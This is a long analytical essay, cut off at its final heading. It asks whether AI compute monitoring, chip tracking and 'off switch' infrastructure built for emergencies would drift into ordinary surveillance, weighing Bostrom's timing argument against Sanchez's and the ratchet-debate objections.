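# Would AI monitoring built for emergencies be turned to ordinary surveillance?

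## What function creep is, and what AI oversight infrastructure consists of

Function creep is the gradual, contestable extension of a system beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Scholars of surveillance, technology and law have long used the term, mostly for databases and tracking systems that a government or company set up for one purpose and later used for another. AI oversight infrastructure is newer and could also be extended this way. It consists of the equipment, records, legal duties and staff that let an authority see how people build and use AI, or stop them. Some proposals for handling dangerous AI would put this infrastructure in place before any emergency, because there may be no time to build it afterwards. Critics expect governments to use it for other purposes in the meantime.

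A record of AI chips is a simple example. The US Congress is considering a bill against the smuggling of advanced chips to China. A working draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would allow the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, including the location and current end-user of each one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In mid-November negotiators were still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

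Suppose the bill passes with that clause, and a few years later a Dutch police force investigating an online fraud asks the Commerce Department which company is running the chips in a data centre outside Rotterdam. The bill doesn't say whether the department may answer. Its only instruction about confidentiality covers later, enhanced security mechanisms, not the record, though other federal rules might still stop officials from replying. A reply would be a secondary use, meaning any use of collected data or installed equipment other than the one originally stated. If such requests become routine and the department starts collecting details that only the police want, the smuggling register will have become a policing register without a vote on the change.

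### Koops's definition

In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) argued that a system for processing data undergoes function creep when its "proper activity" changes in a way that is "imperceptibly transformative" and, for that reason, "contestable". Hundreds of publications a year mention function creep, but for a long time nobody had written a paper on the concept itself.

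A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, so applying the definition requires knowing the system's job first. A "transformative" change is a change in kind. The chip register only grows if it doubles in size because exports double, but it changes in kind if detectives search it for suspects. According to the abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, where Koops presented the paper, the difference between creep and innovation is whether people acknowledge the change as transformative and therefore in need of discussion. A change can therefore happen "imperceptibly" even when a parliament debates it in open session, if the parliament treats it as a small adjustment. Such a change is "contestable" because reasonable people could have objected if anyone had asked them. Koops grants that "creep" is a pejorative word that suggests slowness and stealth, but someone who calls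 a change creep is asking for a debate about it and has not yet won that debate.

The definition does not depend on legality, so a lawful change can be function creep. American prescription databases, for example, began as healthcare tools for doctors, but state laws then explicitly opened them to the police, and in many jurisdictions they now serve criminal investigations. This happened because the political will to redirect the data changed; as *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* observes, "The data does not change." Some lawyers prefer a narrower usage. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) reserves the term for data or tools that an agency redeploys without clear legal authority or safeguards. A judge could apply that test, but it excludes any change authorized by a clear statute with safeguards, and the worry about AI monitoring is partly about what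 future statutes will permit.

Not every new use is a bad one. Driving licences began as a traffic-safety measure and slowly became a general proof of identity, which few people mind. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* points out that using phone records to study disease is itself function creep, since phone companies did not create the records for that purpose. The ethical concern usually arises when the new function is less benign than the old one. The paper describes a common drift from care towards control. For example, some experts think it very likely that governments will reuse phone data gathered for humanitarian crises to predict and prevent unwanted migration.

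*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, raises a more basic objection to the idea of a "proper" activity. It argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is their normal condition, and that powerful interests decide what counts as correct use. Kornweitz also describes a case in which the mere possibility of data sharing put people at risk before any function had changed. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. A foreign data-centre operator might have similar suspicions about an American chip that reports its location.

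### What changes, and by what route

Four kinds of change are worth keeping apart, because a system can undergo one without the others. The AI examples are hypothetical.

- New purposes: a regulator installs power meters to find undeclared AI training, and the tax authority uses the readings to check a company's accounts.
- New users: an immigration agency gets its own login to a register of cloud customers that an AI safety agency set up.
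- Lower thresholds for use: officials who once needed evidence of a catastrophic risk before reading a customer's logs now need only expect the logs to be useful.
- More people covered: an identity check for customers who rent thousands of chips comes to apply to a student who rents one.

Swedish surveillance law went through all four in about forty years, almost entirely by statute. Markus Naarttijärvi traces the sequence in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 act allowed preventive phone-tapping, on a court order, of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport. It was usually used on no more than three people a year. Committees in 1988 and 1989 refused to extend such powers to the wider public, and one wrote that further exceptions were "out of the question." Parliament extended them in 2007, and the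 government cited the 1973 act as proof that the change was not unprecedented. A 2012 law gave police and other law enforcement agencies access to past communications metadata, including device locations, wherever it could be of "particular importance" against crimes that could carry two years in prison. The agencies authorised their own requests until 2019. In 2013 the police and the security service gained the right to direct signals intelligence, although the government had at first kept them at a distance from it.

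In a Verfassungsblog essay, Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from "safeguard rollback", in which the aim of the surveillance stays the same but the conditions on it loosen. In 2015, for instance, Sweden lowered the standard for preventive surveillance of a person whose organisation posed a significant risk, so that it was enough that the person "may be likely" to support the organisation's crimes. The distinction is fair, but any account of what could happen to AI monitoring should include rollbacks too. It makes little difference to someone newly under surveillance whether the purpose widened or the threshold fell, and rollbacks tend to be technical enough that few people notice them.

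Such changes come about most visibly through new legislation, as in Sweden. An authority can also use a power it already has, such as a warrant or a subpoena, to demand data from whoever holds them, without any new legislation. The Rotterdam request might take this form. A third route is reinterpretation, in which officials read the existing words to cover the new use, which is easier when the terms are vague. European data protection law, for example, bars further processing that is "incompatible" with the original purpose, but *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) notes that the law never defines repurposing. This leaves open whether a change of data or algorithm counts as repurposing when the system's task stays the same, and the paper argues that it sometimes should. Finally, an official with access may simply break the rules, for example by looking up a rival firm's computing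 for a friend without any authority to do so.

A court can punish a breach of the rules and may correct a strained reading of them. But it will ordinarily enforce a valid warrant, and it needs grounds in a constitution or treaty to rule against a new statute.

### The layers of AI oversight infrastructure

Most proposals start from compute, the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, catalogued twenty hardware-level mechanisms and rated how close each is to working. With the layers that sit above the hardware, the infrastructure looks roughly like this:

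- Chips can support location verification, which checks where a processor physically is, for example by timing its replies to a trusted server, and could one day carry meters that count its calculations.
- Data centres draw electricity and move data in patterns that permit workload monitoring, the observation of what kind of computation is under way.
- Cloud accounts hold billing records and, under a know-your-customer rule, a verified record of who the customer is.
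- Model use leaves logs of what people asked an AI system to do and of what software agents did on their behalf.
- Incident reports are accounts of serious failures that developers file with a regulator, as the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.
- Inspectors visit a facility and compare what they find with what its owner declared.

These layers are at different stages. Cloud companies already collect billing data for their own reasons. On-chip metering has no working prototype, and Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips carry it. Location verification is somewhere in between. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told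 him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would also accept facility inspections or company attestations instead of location signals.

Lead times of that length are the reason for building in advance. A standby capability is monitoring or intervention that an authority installs early but means to use fully only in an emergency. Even so, parts of it have to operate between emergencies. Somebody has to keep a customer register current and test the meters, and inspectors need regular practice to be effective in an emergency. A standby system therefore produces some data, and employs some people who look at them, from its first year.

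### Equipment, authority and data

Limits on monitoring can apply to the equipment, the legal authority to use it, or the data already collected, and a limit on one may leave the others untouched. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of very large models and operators of large computing clusters to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the legal authority but left in place the records that cloud companies keep for billing and the counters inside Nvidia's H100 chips that track operations, bandwidth and power. A later president who wanted to restore the reports would already have most of the means to do so. Similarly, an agency that deletes its archive can collect new data if its equipment still runs, and switching off the equipment leaves existing data in storage.

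Proposals for keeping emergency monitoring within bounds often include a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sunset clauses respond to the "ratchet" claim that state powers grow in a crisis and do not return to their earlier level afterwards. A sunset clause ends only the legal authority to monitor, so the data and equipment remain unless the drafters also require their deletion or dismantling.

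Purpose limitation is a legal rule that an authority may use data only for the purposes for which it collected them. Its best-known form is Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes." The rule applies to data, and police and intelligence agencies often have mandates broad enough to override it, as Kornweitz points out. It also restricts little when the stated purpose is broad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that the House committee passed, which ties the mechanisms to finding out whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern." The July 2025 working draft, which shows deleted and surviving words together, includes a study of further mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy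 objective" that the Secretary considers appropriate. Hardly any use by the federal government would count as a departure from a purpose that broad.

### Three positions

The first position is to build monitoring early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued in general terms that some technologies may call for preventive powers before the danger is clear. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) makes the narrower proposal that an international body start watching now, using open sources, for loss of control over AI systems. People who hold this view can accept that function creep happens, as long as they think it is a smaller or more easily corrected harm than an emergency that nobody can see.

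The second is not to build the equipment. If function creep is normal for such systems, as Kornweitz maintains, promises about future use offer little protection, and the only dependable limit is not having the equipment at all.

The third is to build only systems that technically resist other uses. The usual method is structured transparency, which means designing a system so that each party learns only the facts it is entitled to, often with several parties' consent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to tracing an AI agent back to the person behind it, but says technical constraints are "necessary but not sufficient" to keep that tracing from becoming routine administrative surveillance. It therefore also proposes an independent oversight body, periodic review with sunset provisions, and published statistics on how often tracing occurs.

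Much of the disagreement is about facts, and writing about function creep has often been weak on them. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a 2024 review of work on Covid-era monitoring, found the discussion of creep "largely speculative". Authors pointed to what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and supposed that the same might happen again. For AI, the case for building early depends on whether an emergency would give enough warning to build the hardware, which takes years. The case against depends on how much the records would reveal about ordinary people rather than warehouses full of chips, and on how often, and by what route, governments have turned comparable systems to policing. The prospects for a middle course depend on whether inspectors elsewhere have kept to a narrow task, whether sunset clauses have ended the powers they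 were attached to, which legal limits held when an agency pushed against them, and whether a technical restriction can survive a government that can order its removal.

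## The case for building the monitoring before an emergency

The most developed argument for building monitoring early comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which AI plays only a small part. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless states become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would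 be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The paper's main example is "easy nukes", an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use one whatever the punishment, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom illustrates what that might require with a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what each wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit.

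### The timing argument

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to wait until a particular danger came into view. Bostrom replies in four steps:

1. Some dangers may give very little warning. A biology lab publishes a result, for example, and a blogger works out how anybody could use it for mass killing. Officials might then have hours or days to act. They might have less than no time, if people can plausibly deny the danger or if explaining it would teach others how to cause it.
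2. A surveillance system that could catch such a person would take many years to build, and winning political support for it would take longer still.
3. The system must therefore exist before the danger is visible.
4. It need not be in full use. A government could develop the means of intrusive surveillance and rapid interception and leave most of that capacity idle, as a standby capability.

He makes a similar case for international agreements. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up its institutions. One country may also change its mind while another is still being persuaded.

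The point about agreements is probably more relevant to AI. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could give states strong incentives to act destructively. He also describes a race in which a developer must either launch a superintelligent machine before it is safe or lose the lead to someone less careful. He is unsure that watching citizens would help with such dangers, and thinks it could worsen conflict between states, although it might make some treaties easier to verify. The timing argument is therefore a fairly direct reason to prepare inspections of AI developers and their hardware, but a weaker reason to monitor the public. The case for monitoring the public is stronger for AI that helps individuals make weapons, since anyone could be the dangerous user.

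The argument is stronger the more likely such dangers are. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are. Nielsen sees a continuum between the two hypotheses and thinks that many disputes about existential risk stem from people's different positions on it. He implicitly held the friendly view for most of his life but now has doubts. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a probability, and history provides little evidence either way, because a past without black balls is consistent with both views.

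### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom admits that a standby system would bring some of the harms of one in full use, and that it may make oppression more likely. He quotes a 2013 warning by Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance, that such a system would be hard to dismantle. Bostrom writes that building the means of "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned." He suggests structured transparency as a partial safeguard, but leaves open how likely it is to work.

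Ordinary policing seems to trouble Bostrom less. He calculates that the Panopticon would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. It would plausibly save money overall even without preventing a catastrophe, because the police could use it to nearly eliminate many forms of crime. Bostrom counts this secondary use as a benefit, though he says his hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Still, the timing argument doesn't require monitoring to be confined to emergencies, so a supporter who wants that limit has to argue for it separately.

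The paper also does not recommend building the monitoring. Bostrom states that it "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments", and he says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known. He gives one reason for stronger surveillance, which others can weigh against the reasons he leaves out.

### What the AI proposals would install

Several AI proposals apply the timing argument, but they differ greatly in what they would build. The most extensive is the "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that governments would need to halt AI development on demand. Governments would have to be able to monitor and evaluate advanced AI work and enforce restrictions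 on it. Barnett and Scher expect that a halt will be necessary, but argue that even people who disagree should want the ability to stop. They leave much of the design to future research, including how to monitor known chips and how to use controls on specialised ones. The Off Switch would probably need most of the chip and data-centre layers, such as location verification, workload monitoring and inspectors.

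Barnett and Scher rate this plan's risk of "bad lock-in" as medium. A stable global dictatorship would be one example of such lock-in. They also give a medium rating to the current light-touch approach, and a high one to a US government project to control AI development worldwide. These ratings are only their judgement, but they are right to compare the plan with its alternatives, since leaving the Off Switch unbuilt would not remove the risk of dictatorship.

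Once a halt began, the monitoring would go from standby to daily use by inspectors for as long as the halt lasted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and a plan for building up to the treaty in stages.

Some researchers are working on the tools that such a treaty would need. Harack (2025) argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now can make more agreements politically possible later, by reducing their costs and the security concerns they raise. The engineering is at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and recomputation,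 which reruns some of the declared work to check whether the results match.

A pilot on one rack falls far short of a system that two rival governments would trust, which supports the premise that monitoring takes years to build. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) disputes that premise, arguing that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without any futuristic technology. If so, governments could do much of the preparation by drafting rules and training staff, and would have less reason to install hardware years ahead. But auditors can visit only the companies they know about, so a secret data centre would remain a problem.

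An early-warning office would be much smaller. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) asked Congress to fund one in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with 15 staff and $8 million a year. It would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year on dangerous capabilities, most of them from five to ten companies. If a developer found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the office would alert the agencies and companies best placed to respond, ideally before the news leaked. The plan would have created reporting duties but put no equipment on chips.

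Kraprayoon and colleagues relied partly on the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, which have since been revoked. They foresaw that the rules might not last and suggested contracts as a fallback. The government could, for instance, agree in a contract not to use the reports in antitrust actions. They also described the office they proposed as a "fire alarm" that could later turn into "more fine-grained, continuous monitoring" if the evidence of danger grew. Congress and the president would have decided on that expansion openly, so it might not count as creep under Koops's definition. But anyone evaluating the proposal in 2024 had good reason to consider the larger office as well as the small one.

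In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability arrive. The signatories' reasoning resembles Bostrom's: AI companies believe they may be close to automating their own research, society may need the option to buy time, and the tools for doing so do not exist yet. The letter would install nothing by itself, and it mentions no register, chip mechanism or inspectorate. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and a person could sign it whether they wanted a full Off Switch or only some shared rules for testing.

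Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has been more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while rejecting a general pause. His five principles would work roughly as follows:

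- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, would prevent a significantly stronger model from helping to build its successors.
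- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These rules would operate all the time, so they are closer to ordinary regulation than to a standby capability. They would mainly apply to a few companies, but one accompanying measure would reach further. Amodei also wants to block China's remote access to data centres, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and cloud providers could hardly do that without something like a know-your-customer rule. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of the plan. It has agreed to outside assessment by the safety nonprofit METR and to a 14-day waiting period, which is shorter than the one Amodei recommends, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

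Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He also considers the outline too weak. His group modelled a 60-to-90-day wait and estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce such a cap only by learning what each company uses its chips for, so this stronger measure would also require more intrusive monitoring.

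The US government has already intervened without a purpose-built monitoring system. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, Fortune reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Officials did not need meters on chips because they were dealing with two well-known American companies that complied. The argument for building monitoring early is stronger for a developer that is hidden, foreign or defiant.

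All of these proposals would require far less monitoring than a camera around every neck. Even the Off Switch would focus on chips and developers, which is practical because the chip supply is so concentrated. TSMC alone manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, and an advisory brief for the UN (2025) noted that verification would therefore need the agreement of relatively few parties. Bostrom himself suggested starting with limited measures, such as tighter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, but he warned that they cover only some dangers and perhaps only for a while.

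For AI, the narrow approach works as long as dangerous systems need many chips. Barnett and Scher observe that frontier training currently takes many thousands of chips, which makes it easy to detect, but that this number could fall. If it did, a register of large cloud customers would have to include small ones to serve the same purpose.

### Would building early lower the risk of misuse?

Bostrom replies to people who fear totalitarianism that waiting could be more dangerous. A relatively safe and well-intentioned project started in a calm period might prevent a riskier one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis. He claims only that this might happen, and he gives no formula or numbers.

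Let *q* be the chance that an emergency comes and a government then builds a monitoring system in haste. Let *b* be the chance that somebody misuses the hasty system, and *a* the chance that somebody misuses the early system at some point in its life. A society that waits faces a total risk of misuse of *q* × *b*, and a society that builds early faces a risk of *a*. Early building therefore lowers the total risk only if

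*a* < *q* × *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9, which makes the limit 0.27. An early system would then reduce the total risk if its chance of misuse were one in five, but increase it if the chance were one in three.

Since *b* cannot exceed 1, the limit cannot exceed *q*. Even if a crash programme were certain to end in abuse, the early system's chance of misuse would have to be lower than the chance of an emergency, because the early system exists whether or not an emergency happens, while the crash programme begins only if one does. If the risk is the same every year, a limit of 0.27 over twenty years allows only about a 1.6 per cent chance of misuse each year.

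The comparison assumes that the early system completely replaces the hasty one. A frightened government might instead add new powers to the ones it already had. If this happens in half of emergencies, whether or not anyone has misused the early system, and the additions are as prone to misuse as a system built from nothing, the limit falls from 0.27 to about 0.16. The comparison also assumes that a society that waits will get no monitoring system unless there is an emergency, which makes early building look worse. Bostrom thinks that a society could also drift into near-total surveillance as it became cheaper and more convenient, which would make the risk of waiting higher than *q* × *b*.

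The inequality also treats every misuse as equally bad. If abuse of the hasty system would do twice as much harm as abuse of the early one, the limit doubles to 0.54. The result also depends on what counts as misuse. Bostrom is thinking of totalitarianism, and a register of chips may be very unlikely to lead to that. But if any use of the register by ordinary police counts, *a* could be close to 1, and the early system would almost certainly fail the test. Its supporters would then have to argue that such uses are mild compared with what a government would do with the hasty system.

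The benefit of averting the emergency is a separate term. Let *d* be the amount by which early building reduces the chance of catastrophe compared with waiting, *C* the harm of the catastrophe and *M* the harm of misuse. Leaving aside the cost of the system, early building is worthwhile if

*d* × *C* > (*a* − *q* × *b*) × *M*

Bostrom makes the same point in words when he writes that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to stabilise civilisation. Suppose that *a* is 0.4, well over the limit of 0.27, and that the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the misuse. Early building would then need to cut the chance of catastrophe by only 1.3 percentage points. If *C* is large enough, almost no record of misuse could settle the case against monitoring, and the dispute would depend on *d*, or whether the monitoring would work. The proposals for AI give little basis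 for estimating *d*. Lifland's modelling comes closest, but it estimates delays in weeks and months, and nobody has shown how much safer a two-month delay would make the world.

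## The case against building it

Someone can oppose standing monitoring without doubting the good faith of the people who install it. Julian Sanchez argued this in a blog post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in June 2013, just after Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. He was answering his colleague Roger Pilon and the law professor Richard Epstein, who had defended the programme and said its critics could not cite a single abuse. Sanchez thought a clean record would have proved little. He also thought they had the facts wrong, since the Justice Department's inspector general had found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records.

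Sanchez imagined a law that put a camera in every home, which the police could switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed that law scrupulously for many years, the cameras would be dangerous, because they would be hard to remove and would give too much power to later officials who turned them against the public, "whether through panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own judgement. The cameras shift the balance of power between the state and its citizens as soon as they are installed. Judging each search on its merits misses this shift, because every search under a good government might be reasonable.

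The danger grows with the power of the equipment. A bad government could do much less harm with a register of warehouses full of chips than with a camera in every bedroom, so a person could accept Sanchez's reasoning and still allow the register, while refusing a meter that reads what each chip computes.

### How idle equipment comes into use

Sanchez's cameras show that later officials could misuse a standby capability. Opponents can argue that they probably would, citing several pressures on the capability while it is unused.

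One reason emergency monitoring could spread to ordinary surveillance is that a monitoring system is expensive to install but cheap to put to each further use. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker, which Sanchez cites, Justice Alito wrote that people had never expected the police to record every movement of a car for a long period, because the police "simply could not" do so. Expense had protected privacy without any help from the law, and a standing system removes that protection. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that AI chips already transmit data about temperature and power consumption, so adding location "requires minimal technical change." That is a good answer to the claim that tracking is infeasible, but the same argument would equally support adding further kinds of monitoring.

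Nvidia has already put one of its monitoring tools to a new use. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor how their chips perform across several data centres (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). By the end of November 2026 it was requiring "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool to prove where their chips were (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). Nvidia made the change openly, and many people would support the new purpose. But in less than a year Nvidia had begun using a tool made for customers to check on them, even though Congress had not yet passed the bill that would require such checks.

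A notorious crime could also put pressure on officials to hand over monitoring logs. Suppose someone plans a bombing with the help of a rented AI model, and a regulator holds logs that might identify the accomplices. The public would know who the victims were, but the other people in the logs wouldn't know they were there, so they couldn't object. An official who refused to hand over the logs would have to defend that decision on television. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept far more than this. He imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, and thinks that after a few cities were destroyed, there would probably be strong support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He uses the example to explain how extreme surveillance could become politically possible, but it also suggests that promises made in calmer times to limit surveillance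 might then count for little.

Agencies also acquire an interest in keeping their programmes. After a year without an emergency, a standby office has no results to show when its budget comes up for renewal, and helping the police with ordinary cases would give it some. In *Statement of Julian Sanchez*, Sanchez (2013) told a Senate committee, without accusing anyone of lying, that the employees of every agency "naturally tend to believe" their programmes are essential. For example, intelligence officials had praised the federally funded "fusion centers" as a vital tool before a Senate investigation found that they had produced no useful counterterrorism intelligence. But an agency's attachment to a programme doesn't always save it. Sanchez also mentions that the NSA stopped one bulk collection of internet metadata in 2011.

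Secrecy can hide a change from anyone who might object. The phone-records programme rested on a law about records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court interpreted this to cover practically everyone's records, reasoning that some of them would turn out to be relevant. The court also imposed rules on how the NSA could use the data, and later found that the agency had violated them so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively." A writer for the law forum Just Security noted that outsiders had little information before Snowden's disclosures. Sanchez adds that overseers are more likely to discover accidents than deliberate abuse, since only deliberate abusers cover their tracks. He retells the historian Athan Theoharis's story about a member of Congress who kept making improper requests for FBI files. Each time, the bureau sent a formal letter of refusal with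 an agent who was carrying the files in his briefcase.

A weakness of the argument from secrecy is that nobody can test it until the files are opened. If secrecy hides abuse, a clean record can't count in a system's favour. Sanchez himself thought it "entirely plausible" that nothing like the political spying of the 1960s had happened in the previous decade.

Better analysis makes old records more useful. An archive does less harm when nobody has time to read it. East Germany needed a large secret police force, plus informants amounting to 1 per cent of the population, as an OpenAI employee recalls in a personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. Language models could now do much of that work. The essay cites research by Lermen and colleagues in which models identified, at scale, the people behind supposedly anonymous data. A list of cloud customers that seems harmless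 this year could become revealing once a later model links it to other records, even if officials collect nothing new. The essay also points out that AI can scale up oversight. That would help only if the overseers got access, which the agency they oversee might control.

Finally, people get used to being watched. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that a series of small intrusions leaves a society "gradually conditioned to being watched." People once feared that street cameras would end privacy, but now they walk past them. Sweden's government made similar use of its narrow 1973 act when it defended wider preventive surveillance in 2007.

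If these pressures are real, the risk of misuse in any one year should rise as a system ages. If, purely for illustration, the risk were 0.5 per cent in the first year and rose by a quarter of a percentage point each year, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 5 per cent over the first five years and 44 per cent over twenty. A review after five years would very likely find nothing wrong, and reviewers might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the safeguards were enough. Overseers may also learn from experience, which would reduce the risk as the system ages. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

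### Do emergency powers ratchet upward?

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet claim its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. He found that the government expanded sharply during the two world wars and the Great Depression. It shrank after each crisis, but stayed larger than it would have been if the crisis had never happened. The size it would have reached without the crisis may be larger than its size beforehand. Higgs was less interested in budgets than in scope, meaning the range of decisions over which officials claim authority. A crisis leaves behind agencies, statutes and court precedents, and a public that has come to think of the new powers as normal.

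Emergency powers can outlast the emergency they were created for and be used in a different one. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war with Germany, and in March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt invoked it to close the country's banks.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the ratchet, arguing that its supporters had no convincing account of why powers that rise in a crisis could not fall again afterwards. American governments have given up many wartime restrictions, including Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus and the internment of Japanese Americans, and after many wars Americans have stronger civil liberties than they had in the nineteenth century. A power that does survive may do so because the crisis revealed a lasting need for it.

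The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Higgs wrote mainly about control of the economy and Posner and Vermeule about civil liberties. Higgs's argument also has a gap, because governments grew in the twentieth century for many reasons besides crises. Sweden, for example, stayed out of both world wars and still acquired one of the largest public sectors in the world. The gap in Posner and Vermeule's argument is that the best examples of reversal, such as internment, come from powers that were expensive to keep. An internment camp needs guards and food every day and closes when the government stops paying for them, while a chip meter keeps running at almost no cost.

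A researcher could test the two views by listing emergency powers without first checking which survived, since famous powers are often famous because they lasted. For each power, the researcher would record what the law allowed, how often officials used it and what equipment they had, before the crisis, at its height and perhaps ten years later. The researcher would then compare the last measurement with a baseline, such as a similar country that escaped the crisis. Higgs's thesis predicts that most powers would stay above the baseline and that officials would revive some of the dormant ones for new purposes. If Posner and Vermeule are right, most would return to the baseline, with some exceptions above it and some below. The researcher would still have to judge whether a surviving power had met a continuing need.

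Controls on AI hardware are a small example that partly supports both sides. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how the Biden administration's export controls "ratcheted up" in about two years. They began as narrow limits on what China could buy and grew into a rule on the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide, largely because smuggling and workarounds kept exposing gaps. A month after Ball's paper, the Trump administration dropped the worldwide rule, just before companies had to comply. But it kept controls on exports to China, and Congress is now considering tracking the chips.

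Sanchez's argument could hold even if emergency powers usually recede, because one bad government would be enough to switch on the cameras.

### Backdoors and the right to compute

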